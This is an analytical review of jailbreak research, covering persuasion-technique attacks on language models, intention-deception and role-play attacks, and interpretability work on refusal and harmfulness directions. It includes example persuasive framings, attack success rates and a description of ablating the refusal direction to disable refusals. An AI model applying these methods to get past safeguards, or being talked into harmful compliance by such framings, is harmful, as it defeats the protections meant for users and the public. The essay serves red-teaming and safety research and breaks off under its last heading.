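*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, with impersonation and fictional scenarios in one and persuasion in another. A pretended research purpose belongs with impersonation and fictional scenarios, but appeals to "real or fabricated authority" count as persuasion, so both families include false statements.

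### Forty techniques and a model that applies them

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to compile a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques. They say the techniques are grouped into 13 broader strategies, although their table lists 15. They define each technique and give an example of using it to persuade someone to stop smoking. The table below shows eight of the techniques. The first example is shortened from the paper, and the others are new examples for the same request.

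| Technique | Strategy | Said to a friend who smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Information-based | Smoking raises your risk of lung cancer, and quitting reverses some of the damage. |
| Authority endorsement | Credibility-based | The health ministry advises every smoker to quit. |
| Social proof | Norm-based | Most of our friends have given up. |
| Foot-in-the-door | Commitment-based | You agreed to skip one cigarette, so now try a whole day. |
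| Negative emotional appeal | Emotion-based | Your daughter worries whenever she hears you cough. |
| Time pressure | Scarcity-based | The free course closes on Friday. |
| Threats | Threat | Quit, or I'm moving out. |
| Misrepresentation | Deception | Speaking as a doctor, I advise you to stop. (The speaker is not a doctor.) |

Zeng and colleagues class 31 persuasion techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, depending on whether they harm the person being persuaded. They class only three of the 40 as deception: false promises, misrepresentation and false information.

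A persuasive adversarial prompt is a refused request rewritten with one of these techniques. To produce such prompts in bulk, the team needed a model that could apply any technique to any request, but safety-trained models often refuse to rewrite harmful requests. The team therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on a small set of examples, each containing a plain request, the name of a technique and a persuasive version of the request. The first version of this paraphraser was trained on only 120 examples, three per technique, all rewrites of a single request, but it could rewrite other requests too. In a check of its output, 92.9% of the prompts applied the intended technique and fewer than 10% overlapped with other methods such as fictional scenes.

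If the paraphraser is given a request to borrow an umbrella and the technique "favor", it might write that the speaker watered the owner's plants last summer. This would be made up, because the paraphraser has no information about the person asking and has to invent whatever favour, friend or expert the technique calls for. A testimonial requires this kind of invention, although a logical appeal does not. Falsehoods are therefore probably much more common in these prompts than one would expect from three techniques out of 40. "Deception" would still be the wrong name for the whole class, because some of the prompts may argue from true premises.

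### Scanning one model with every technique

In their first experiment, Zeng and colleagues examined which techniques worked on which requests. They took 14 risk categories from OpenAI's usage policies and had GPT-4 write three harmful requests for each, 42 in all. The paraphraser wrote 20 versions of every request with every technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. They tested the prompts on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

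GPT-3.5 blocked all 42 plain requests, but in every category some persuasive prompts succeeded. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Threats were less effective. The model was most vulnerable to requests about fraud and illegal activity, and it resisted requests about hate and violence better. Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers can train against hate speech more easily because existing guidelines define it more clearly.

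The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeal worked well for unauthorised legal advice and less well for political campaigning, and the reverse was true of negative emotional appeal. Each comparison rests on 60 prompts, but these are versions of only three requests, so one unusual request could change the result considerably.

The scan measures the share of prompts that succeed, whereas an attack success rate measures the share of goals achieved. The scan also compares the persuasive prompts only with the bare requests. A rewritten request is longer and often more softly worded than the original, and it may ask for something slightly different, so some of the gain could come from those changes rather than from the persuasion.

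### What ten trials do to a success rate

Other papers usually quote the figure from the second experiment. Zeng and colleagues trained a new paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the scan and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. For each request, they tried one technique after another, each in a fresh conversation, until the judge classified a response as a jailbreak. Within ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama-2-7B, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4.

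A "trial" here means a run through all 40 techniques, so ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request. With that many attempts, even a very unreliable attack will look reliable. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 33\%,\qquad 1-0.99^{120}\approx 70\%,\qquad 1-0.99^{400}\approx 98\%$$

after one, three and ten trials. Real prompts are not independent and requests differ in difficulty, so these numbers don't estimate the true chance per prompt. They do show that a rate of 92% within ten trials says little about how a model would respond to one persuasive message from an ordinary user. As with PAIR, each further prompt also gives the judge another chance to accept a failed answer by mistake.

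The results after three trials, or up to 120 prompts, allow a comparison with other attacks:

| Target | Persuasive prompts | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The extra seven trials mattered most for Llama-2, where success rose from 68% to 92%. On GPT-4 it rose by only four points.

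Zeng and colleagues gave PAIR 40 streams of three rounds so that it had the same number of prompts as their paraphraser. But the paraphraser had already learned from a scan of 33,600 prompts, which the comparison doesn't count. PAIR's results also vary a lot between papers. Its success rate on Llama-2 was 30% here, far above the 4% and 0% in the earlier tests.

Persuasion never succeeded on the two Claude models, and no other attack succeeded more than 4% of the time on either. Zeng and colleagues give Anthropic's use of feedback from AI models in training as a possible reason, but they did not test this. They also suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better, citing GPT-4's higher success rate than GPT-3.5's in the early trials. The difference was small, though. After three trials, persuasion had succeeded on 44 of 50 requests (88%) with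 GPT-4 and 43 (86%) with GPT-3.5, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead by one request.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the method works beyond its original targets. The researchers ran several published attacks against four small open models, then tried the resulting prompts on ten other models, including newer and larger ones. Persuasive adversarial prompts succeeded 69.9% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for prompts from TAP and 18.4% for the plain requests. Persuasive prompts may transfer better than TAP's partly because the paraphraser writes them without seeing any reply from the target, whereas TAP adapts each prompt to the model it is attacking.

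### Testing persuasion against matched controls

None of these experiments isolates the effect of persuasion from everything else that changes when a model rewrites a request. Meincke and colleagues tried to do so with the methods of social psychology. They tested the seven principles of persuasion set out by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the authority condition, for example, the user mentions talking to a world-famous AI developer who said that the model would help. In the control, the same assurance comes from a man who knows nothing about AI.

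The team tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. Each conversation asked the model either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. It often refused both requests. The team ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, persuasion principle and condition, 28,000 in total. Another model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

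The researchers now call that study preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers dropped the insult request and asked about synthesizing six regulated substances, with 500 conversations per combination and 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% without a persuasion principle to 51.3% with one. The table shows both rates for each principle.

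| Principle | What the prompt adds | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 31.9% / 72.4% | 4.7% / 95.2% | 25% / 35% |
| Commitment | A smaller request, already granted | 18.8% / 100% | 0.7% / 100% | 47% / 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28.3% / 49.6% | 99.9% / 99.6% | 19% / 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done first | 12.2% / 22.5% | 85.4% / 92.3% | 24% / 31% |
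| Scarcity | Little time | 13.2% / 85.1% | 47.9% / 77.0% | 54% / 63% |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 90.4% / 95.8% | 1.0% / 17.5% | 57% / 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2.1% / 46.5% | 29.6% / 54.2% | 23% / 45% |

In the control conditions, which were not meant to persuade, GPT-4o mini explained the synthesis of lidocaine in anywhere from 0.7% to 99.9% of conversations, depending on the control prompt. That range is far wider than the average effect of persuasion. Seemingly neutral wording can determine whether this model refuses, so the measured size of each persuasion effect depends heavily on the control that the researchers happened to write. The authority control may even have lowered compliance, because it has someone with no knowledge of AI vouch for the request.

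Commitment was the most effective principle in both studies. It was also the most reliable when the team repeated the 2025 experiment with three more insults and two more drugs, although the order of the other principles changed. In a commitment prompt, the user asks for something mild, gets it, and then asks for something related that the model would normally refuse. The user need not say anything false, so "deception" is too narrow a label for persuasive prompts.

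Commitment also seems to have the weakest control. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published in 2026, the control is the bare question, while the persuasive version follows a full answer about a related substance. That earlier answer may create something like a wish to be consistent, but it also puts a detailed example of compliance into the text the model is continuing. The comparison is cleaner for unity, where the example prompts describe an imagined scene in both conditions and change only whether a stranger or a relative asks the question, yet compliance nearly doubled with the unity prompts.

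### How far the results carry over to newer models

In the 2026 study, compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. This replicated the earlier study's finding on models from three companies, but the average gain was 16 percentage points, compared with about 39 in the earlier study. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* (2026) reports the smaller gain as good news, since newer models seem harder to persuade.

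Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to the earlier study's model, which was small and did not reason before answering, and partly to its insult request, which was easier. The insult can't account for much of the difference, because in 2025 persuasion raised compliance with the lidocaine request alone by 38 points, almost exactly as much as with the insult. The change in models is a likelier cause, but the team also changed the substances and the prompts, so the two studies don't measure how much models have improved.

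Another limit is that the 16-point effect was measured on borderline requests. After a pilot, the researchers picked compounds that models neither always refused nor always complied with. This was sensible, because persuasion can't show an effect where a model refuses everything or nothing. In a pilot with GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases, and in the rest the model was already at one extreme or the other.

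Partial answers also make the 2026 study's rates harder to interpret. The study graded responses as refusal, partial compliance that left out key quantities or temperatures, or full compliance. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the headline rates as compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that they include partial answers. Zeng and colleagues would have counted such answers as failed attacks. The study tested the smaller, cheaper models of three families and gives no figures for the largest ones.

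### Persuasion over several attempts and several turns

Zeng and colleagues limited themselves to one technique in one message. Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 rewrite its persuasive prompts over four rounds. After each round it received a single score that summed up how well the whole set of prompts had done against five models. Success rose from 64% to 90% on GPT-4, from 60% to 84% on Vicuna and from 36% to 68% on Llama-2. (One of their tables swaps the columns for Vicuna and Llama-2. Their overall scores fit only the order given here.)

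Ke and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which is a much weaker test than a top score for harmfulness. They also stopped after the fourth round because the prompts had begun to stray from the original requests and get irrelevant answers. Irrelevant answers contain no refusal and so count as successes, which means some of the earlier apparent progress may also have come from prompts that strayed. The team had a step for catching such prompts, but it relied on manual judgement.

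A more recent attack keeps up a false purpose for a whole conversation. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), Wang, Sycara and Xie use an attacker model that invents a respectable reason for its questions and keeps to it from the first turn. Earlier multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo start with neutral questions and approach the subject gradually, whereas this one is on the subject from the start and misrepresents only why the user is asking.

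Wang, Sycara and Xie were mainly interested in GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a method called safe completion. Under the older approach, a model classifies a request as acceptable or not, then answers or refuses. With safe completion, the developer rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can, so it may decline part of a request and offer an alternative. They found that the alternative could itself be harmful, which they call para-jailbreaking. In the detective example, the assistant might decline to name the murderer but list the most important clues, which might identify him.

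The table gives results on 100 AdvBench requests, with Qwen-Plus as the attacker model.

| Target | Total success | Direct answer | Harmful alternative only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 12% | 51% |

Crescendo and another older multi-turn attack each succeeded on at most 2% of the same requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The large gap shows that some models from 2025 remained vulnerable to prompts made of ordinary language. It does not show how much the false purpose contributed, because the new attack also searches differently, exploring several branches of a conversation and choosing its next question based on the last reply. A better comparison would have used the same search without the false purpose. The team also offers a theorem that intention deception increases para-jailbreaking,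 but the theorem assumes that deception makes harmful alternatives more likely at some turn, which is most of the conclusion.

More than four fifths of the successes on GPT-5 were harmful alternatives. Whether these count as jailbreaks depends on how harmful they really were, and therefore on the judge. Either way, an attacker who gets one has less control than the total suggests, because the model declined the question and the attacker didn't choose what it offered instead.

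### Rhetoric chosen by debating models

In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own rhetoric. Two agents debate a factual claim in four phases, one arguing for the true verdict and the other for the false one. In each phase, an agent chooses one of three classical modes of persuasion for its argument: logic (logos), emotion (pathos) or credibility (ethos). Choices that score well against the opponent become more probable later. The attacker then gives the resulting passage to another model as evidence and asks it to check the claim.

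With Qwen3-32B in every role and no defence in place, the target returned the attacker's verdict in 98.8% of cases on average. This rate is less impressive given that the target received only the claim and the misleading passage, with no opposing evidence. In an estimated 23.5% of trials, it would have given the wrong verdict even without the passage, but excluding those trials hardly changes the success rate.

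Adapting the rhetoric seems to have added little, apparently because a fluent argument for the wrong side was enough in any style. Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 97.9% with adaptation, 96.4% when the mode of rhetoric was drawn at random from the mix that game theory recommends, and 95.6% when it was drawn at random with equal chances for all three modes.

The experiment is evidence that text can mislead a model about facts, but it is not a jailbreak, because the target is not persuaded to break a rule. The target's task is to judge a claim, which it has no reason to refuse, and Huang and colleagues say their method does not work by bypassing safety training. Safety training did hinder the attacker, a debating agent that declined to argue for a clear falsehood about health in 11 of the 24 failures in the main test.

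### Are models persuaded as people are?

Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models act as if they had human motives, although they lack human biology and experience. A simpler explanation is that a persuasive prompt resembles training text in which somebody went on to comply, which makes compliance a likely continuation.

The two views overlap, because the researchers who speak of parahuman behaviour also give the second explanation. In 2025 they predicted that credentials would raise compliance because credentials often come before agreement in written text. Giarrusso and colleagues likewise say that models learn patterns of social influence from human dialogue. Zeng and colleagues offer thin evidence for this. They found that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text. The count shows that people write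 about persuasion, but not how often persuasive requests in the collection are granted.

The main disagreement is over how far human psychology predicts what models do. All seven principles raised compliance in models from three companies, which supports the comparison with humans. The way some attempts backfired also supports it, because people too resist when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their hidden drafts that the user was trying to flatter them, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance "rates plummet" when a model detects a tactic. But developers train models to resist manipulation, and that training would produce the same result without any human-like resentment.

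The size of the effects is harder to explain by human psychology. Meincke and colleagues say that the effects measured in 2025 were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. People don't usually go from almost never agreeing to always agreeing because they have already done one favour, as GPT-4o mini did with the lidocaine request. The model's sensitivity to the wording of the control prompts also looks more like a property of text prediction than of social judgement.

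A third possibility is that some of the cues work as evidence that a request is harmless. A question that is common in university courses is more likely to be innocent, and a careful person might answer it for that reason. The model would then be judging risk from a claim it can't verify. This could explain part of the effect of social proof and authority, but not why praise should matter.

Testing cues that matter to people but seldom precede agreement in written text would help to separate these accounts. Meincke and Shapiro described something close to this in their interview with Dolan. They said that telling a model that a survey of people favoured compliance made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect. This result counts against their team's 2025 suggestion that models might behave as if they wanted to fit in with other language models. It fits the training-text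 account better, since the text that models learn from contains many examples of people following other people and very few of anyone following a survey of AIs. But Meincke and Shapiro gave no figures for the comparison, and a model might also have good reason to treat a survey of people as the better guide.

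## Why a change of framing can change a refusal

The persuasion experiments measured how much a change of wording raises compliance but did not explain why it does. Suppose a school's homework assistant may give quiz answers to teachers but not to pupils. It refuses a request for the answers to Friday's geography quiz "so that I can get full marks", but grants a request for the same answers "so that I can mark the papers".

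There are at least three possible explanations. The stated purpose may strengthen the model's tendency to help until it outweighs the tendency to refuse. Safety training may never have covered this kind of wording. Or the assistant may have responded sensibly to what it was told, since most people who mention marking papers are probably teachers. The explanation could vary between prompts, and more than one could apply to the same prompt.

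### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two failure modes, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts stated purposes such as research or education in this category, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same with harmful requests disguised as educational questions.

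The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. In 2023, GPT-4 could read requests written in a standard text encoding and answered 34% of the harmful ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, which made it safer against this attack.

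Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives by comparing attacks with closely matched controls on 32 harmful requests. When they told GPT-4 to open its reply with an enthusiastic sentence, it answered 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when they told it to open with "Hello!". When they gave it rules against typical refusal phrases, it answered 25%, and when they reversed those rules, it answered none. The content of the instructions evidently mattered, but the numbers are small, and the difference between the two openings, seven requests against two, could be chance.

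Their results for role play are harder to assign to one failure mode. The best role-play template succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless control request under these templates, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format as much as the harm. This fits mismatched generalisation, because refusal depended on which formats the training had covered. But the training might also have worked by strengthening refusal against the competing goal of following instructions.

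Sometimes the opposite seems to happen, and safety training interferes with legitimate fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play villains less faithfully than good characters, especially when the part calls for deceit or manipulation.

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve either problem. The conflict lies in the training objectives, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. They acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they could not inspect the internals of the commercial models.

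Evidence from inside open models helps to separate the explanations. The table sets out what each predicts for the request about marking papers.

| Explanation | Why the assistant answers | What its hidden states should show | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Helping outweighs refusing | Harm registers, but refusal is weak | Stronger or weaker instructions to help |
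| Mismatched generalisation | Safety training missed this wording | Either harm or refusal fails to register | Safety training on similar wording |
| Ambiguity | The sender is probably a teacher | Harm registers weakly, if at all | A more or less believable purpose |

Mismatched generalisation makes the least definite prediction, because Wei and colleagues did not say whether the model fails to recognise harm in unfamiliar wording or recognises it but does not refuse.

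### A direction for refusal

A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in that space that controls refusal. It studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its hidden states at the template tokens, the fixed markers that the software inserts between the user's message and the reply. They then subtracted the average state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

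$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x(t),$$

where H is the harmful set, B the harmless set and x(t) the hidden state for instruction t. Each combination of layer and token position gives one such difference. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best for switching refusal off and on in a separate validation set.

To switch refusal off, they removed the part of every hidden state that lies along this direction:

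$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r,$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and r̂ pointed along the first axis, the result would be (0, 4). Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer. Adding r to the hidden states had the opposite effect. Asked for three benefits of yoga, one model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

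This is causal evidence, because changing the hidden states changed the behaviour. But it doesn't establish what the direction represents. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models normally refuse, so the subtraction can't separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

Later work also casts doubt on the idea that there is only one direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, including refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and found different directions for different kinds of refusal. But pushing along any of them had much the same effect: more refusals of harmful requests came with more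 refusals of harmless ones.

### Separating harm from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last template token before the reply. Leaving out the template tokens after the message lowered the models' refusal rates on harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85%. This suggests that much of the refusal forms only after the model has processed the whole message.

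They then computed the average hidden state for harmful requests that a model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They compared these averages with the hidden states of the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the message, the exceptions were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness, but at the end of the template they were closer to the average that matched the model's behaviour. A model could thus represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

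To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about how to "kill the lights" in a room, the right answer is "No". Pushing the model's hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The two pushes could not have had different effects if a single signal represented both harm and refusal.

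The same measurements help separate successful jailbreaks in which the model no longer registers the request as harmful from those in which it registers the harm and complies anyway. The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the harmfulness signal still placed on the harmful side.

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Jailbreak templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
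| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Optimised suffixes almost always left the harmfulness signal in place. Of the successful persuasive prompts, between 25% and 58% registered as harmless and the rest still registered as harmful, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover all persuasion. The exact shares depend on a cut-off of zero, which Zhao and colleagues chose for simplicity and say may not be the best value.

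A low reading also doesn't prove that persuasion misled the model, since some of the rewritten requests may be less harmful than the originals. Llama Guard 3 labelled even fewer of the persuasive prompts as unsafe, which fits either explanation.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The DAN persona left the harmfulness signal high and reduced the refusal signal. PAIR's rewritten requests reduced the harmfulness signal, and an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks reduced both signals. The paper reports a high refusal signal for PAIR's successful prompts, which is inconsistent with its statement that successful attacks suppress that signal. If the high reading is right, a high refusal signal before the reply does not always produce a refusal.

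Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness signal during the first 32 tokens of the reply. It was strong for both DAN and PAIR, even though PAIR's prompts had not triggered it beforehand. They conclude that models recognise harmful content while writing it, too late to change the reply. However, they derived their directions from harmful requests in one dataset and general conversation in another. These datasets differ in subject matter as well as harmfulness, so part of the signal may reflect a dangerous topic.

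### What role play changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, reduced that problem by pairing each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. They placed both versions inside four role-play prompts, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response, without disguising the request. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, role play lowered average refusal rates on harmful requests from 41–99% to 0–10%.

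For each model they measured the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and benign requests, first without role play (r) and then with it (δ). Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains along the original direction. In the later layers of three models, the score at the request was 0.75 to 0.80 for requests that the model refused only without role play. The score for these requests was 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. For requests that the model still refused under role play, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

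On this evidence, role play mostly leads a model to comply even though it registers the harm. However, some of the gap between the two positions could arise because these models process text from left to right, so the hidden states at the request can't reflect any instructions that come after it. Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism. In the Llama and Qwen tests, they also removed a short system message when they added the role play, but Gemma had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

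They also edited the hidden states at the start of the reply to undo the effect of the role play. The best settings restored refusal in every case, but they had tested the edits on the same requests used to derive them. On other requests, undoing the effect of the scenario raised refusal by 59 percentage points in Llama and 75 in Gemma when the prompt contained no persona. It also raised refusal of benign requests, by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edits therefore control refusal, but they don't restore the model's ability to refuse only harmful requests.

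In the role play, adding the response instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 54 points on average, and adding a scenario to the instructions raised it by 38. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12. The strong effect of the instructions fits the competing objectives explanation, in which following instructions conflicts with refusing. Mismatched generalisation could also explain it, since safety training may have covered scenarios and instructions separately but not together.

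### Comparison with optimised suffixes

To test how an optimised suffix affects the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions by themselves, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal signal stayed high with the random suffixes but fell almost to the level of harmless instructions with the optimised one.

They traced part of the drop to eight attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. These heads normally draw on the instruction and add to the refusal signal. With the optimised suffix, they drew more on the suffix and less on the instruction. This account is detailed, but it covers only one suffix on one very small model.

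In these experiments, suffixes and role play both weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common mechanism across 25 types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each effective type, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change in the model's hidden state when they added the jailbreak to a request. The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction.

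They then subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak while the model processed successful jailbreaks of various types. Subtracting the vector from GCG's unreadable strings stopped every jailbreak, including the readable ones, in the test sets for three models. When they subtracted random vectors of the same length instead, 57% to 66% of the jailbreaks still worked on those models.

Readable and optimised jailbreaks therefore share an internal effect, but they may not work in the same way. Every successful jailbreak moves a model from refusing to answering, so the vectors would share that change even if the attacks caused it differently. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) found that successful GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN prompts moved closer to harmless prompts in the models' hidden states than failed ones did. The models may have represented the successful prompts as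 less harmful, or the similarity may only reflect that the models answer both kinds of prompt.

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by reducing the harmfulness signal. The signal fell for most successful jailbreaks, but larger drops did not consistently go with higher success rates. On Qwen 14B, one role-play prompt succeeded 97% of the time with a relatively small drop. A prompt that hides the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops overall but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Ball and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

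They also took their main readings in a marker at the end of the instruction, where later results from Zhao and colleagues suggest the readings would mostly reflect refusal. When they averaged over the whole instruction instead, the drops were smaller in three of the four models. A preliminary attempt to measure helpfulness directly, which would have been the best test of competing objectives, was inconclusive.

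### When the request is ambiguous

A teacher and a pupil can send the homework assistant exactly the same message about marking papers. Let p be the probability that the sender is a teacher, b the benefit of helping a teacher and h the harm of helping a pupil. Answering is the better choice if

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,h.$$

If 90% of the senders are teachers, refusing is better only if the harm of answering a pupil is more than nine times the benefit of answering a teacher. That seems unlikely for a geography quiz, but it could easily be true of a dangerous request. An assistant that answers a pupil who lied has acted reasonably on false information, so its safety training has not necessarily failed.

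This explanation predicts that plausible purposes work better than implausible ones and that any stated purpose matters less as the possible harm grows. It is incomplete because it can't explain why praise raised compliance in the persuasion experiments.

The internal measurements also don't settle how much ambiguity explains. The persuasive prompts that registered as harmless fit this explanation best, but a strong harmfulness signal doesn't rule it out. When a teacher asks how pupils cheat, for example, a model could register the topic as bad and still correctly treat the request as legitimate.

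A direct test would use pairs like the two quiz messages, change only the stated purpose, and measure both signals. Some purposes would have no bearing on risk, such as wanting the answers because geography is interesting. If those purposes raised compliance as much as marking papers did, the assistant would not be weighing who was likely to be asking. The existing experiments change too much at once to test this. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the request fixed, but their role-play prompts added a persona, instructions, and a professional or academic setting together.

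Reading the harmfulness signal during the reply would not help with the quiz, because the list of answers is the same whoever receives it. Chua and colleagues call a model "genuinely deceived" if it registers neither the request nor its own output as harmful. Their method needs at least one of those signals, and they leave the case with neither as an open problem.

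## What control over a model's output means and how it is measured

A model that stops refusing may still give a useless reply. The homework assistant could agree to help with the quiz and then get the answers wrong, or chat about geography without answering any of the questions. Researchers have to decide how much of the reply the attacker needs to determine before they can test whether readable prompts give weaker control than optimised strings.

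### Four grades of control

Suppose an assistant is not allowed to solve arithmetic problems, and a pupil asks it how many tulips are left if a gardener plants six rows of eight and five die. The weakest grade of control is non-refusal, which covers any reply other than a refusal. An on-goal answer attempts the tulip problem. A correct answer gives 43. Required output is a reply that contains a chosen verdict, follows a chosen format or matches an exact string, such as "The answer is 43." with nothing before or after it.

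The table gives invented counts for 100 attempts.

| Grade of control | What the reply must do | Replies out of 100 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | Say anything except a refusal | 80 | – |
| On-goal answer | Attempt the tulip problem | 60 | 75% |
| Correct answer | Give 43 | 45 | 75% |
| Required output | Consist of "The answer is 43." | 9 | 20% |

A researcher could report a success rate of 80%, 60%, 45% or 9% for the same 100 replies. The counts shrink steadily only because this pupil wants the correct answer. If he needed the assistant to give the wrong answer, "The answer is 41.", to fool a friend, no reply could be both correct and what he needed. The same is true for an attacker who has to defend a false position in a debate.

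Much early work measured only whether the model refused. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows GCG's original test, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This test counts an irrelevant reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases, and a complete answer as a failure if it includes the word "illegal", which is on the list. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) has a separate class for replies that don't refuse but are unrelated to the goal, and counts a full success only if the answer is relevant, detailed and accurate.

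Even the lower grades are hard to measure. The evaluators in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of the replies that broke the rules and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. Some of that error may come from the reference labels, since one person supplied most of them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared widely used evaluators on the same data and found that they use different definitions of success. The best performer, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, which should make it harder for an off-topic reply to pass.

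### Replies that comply without helping

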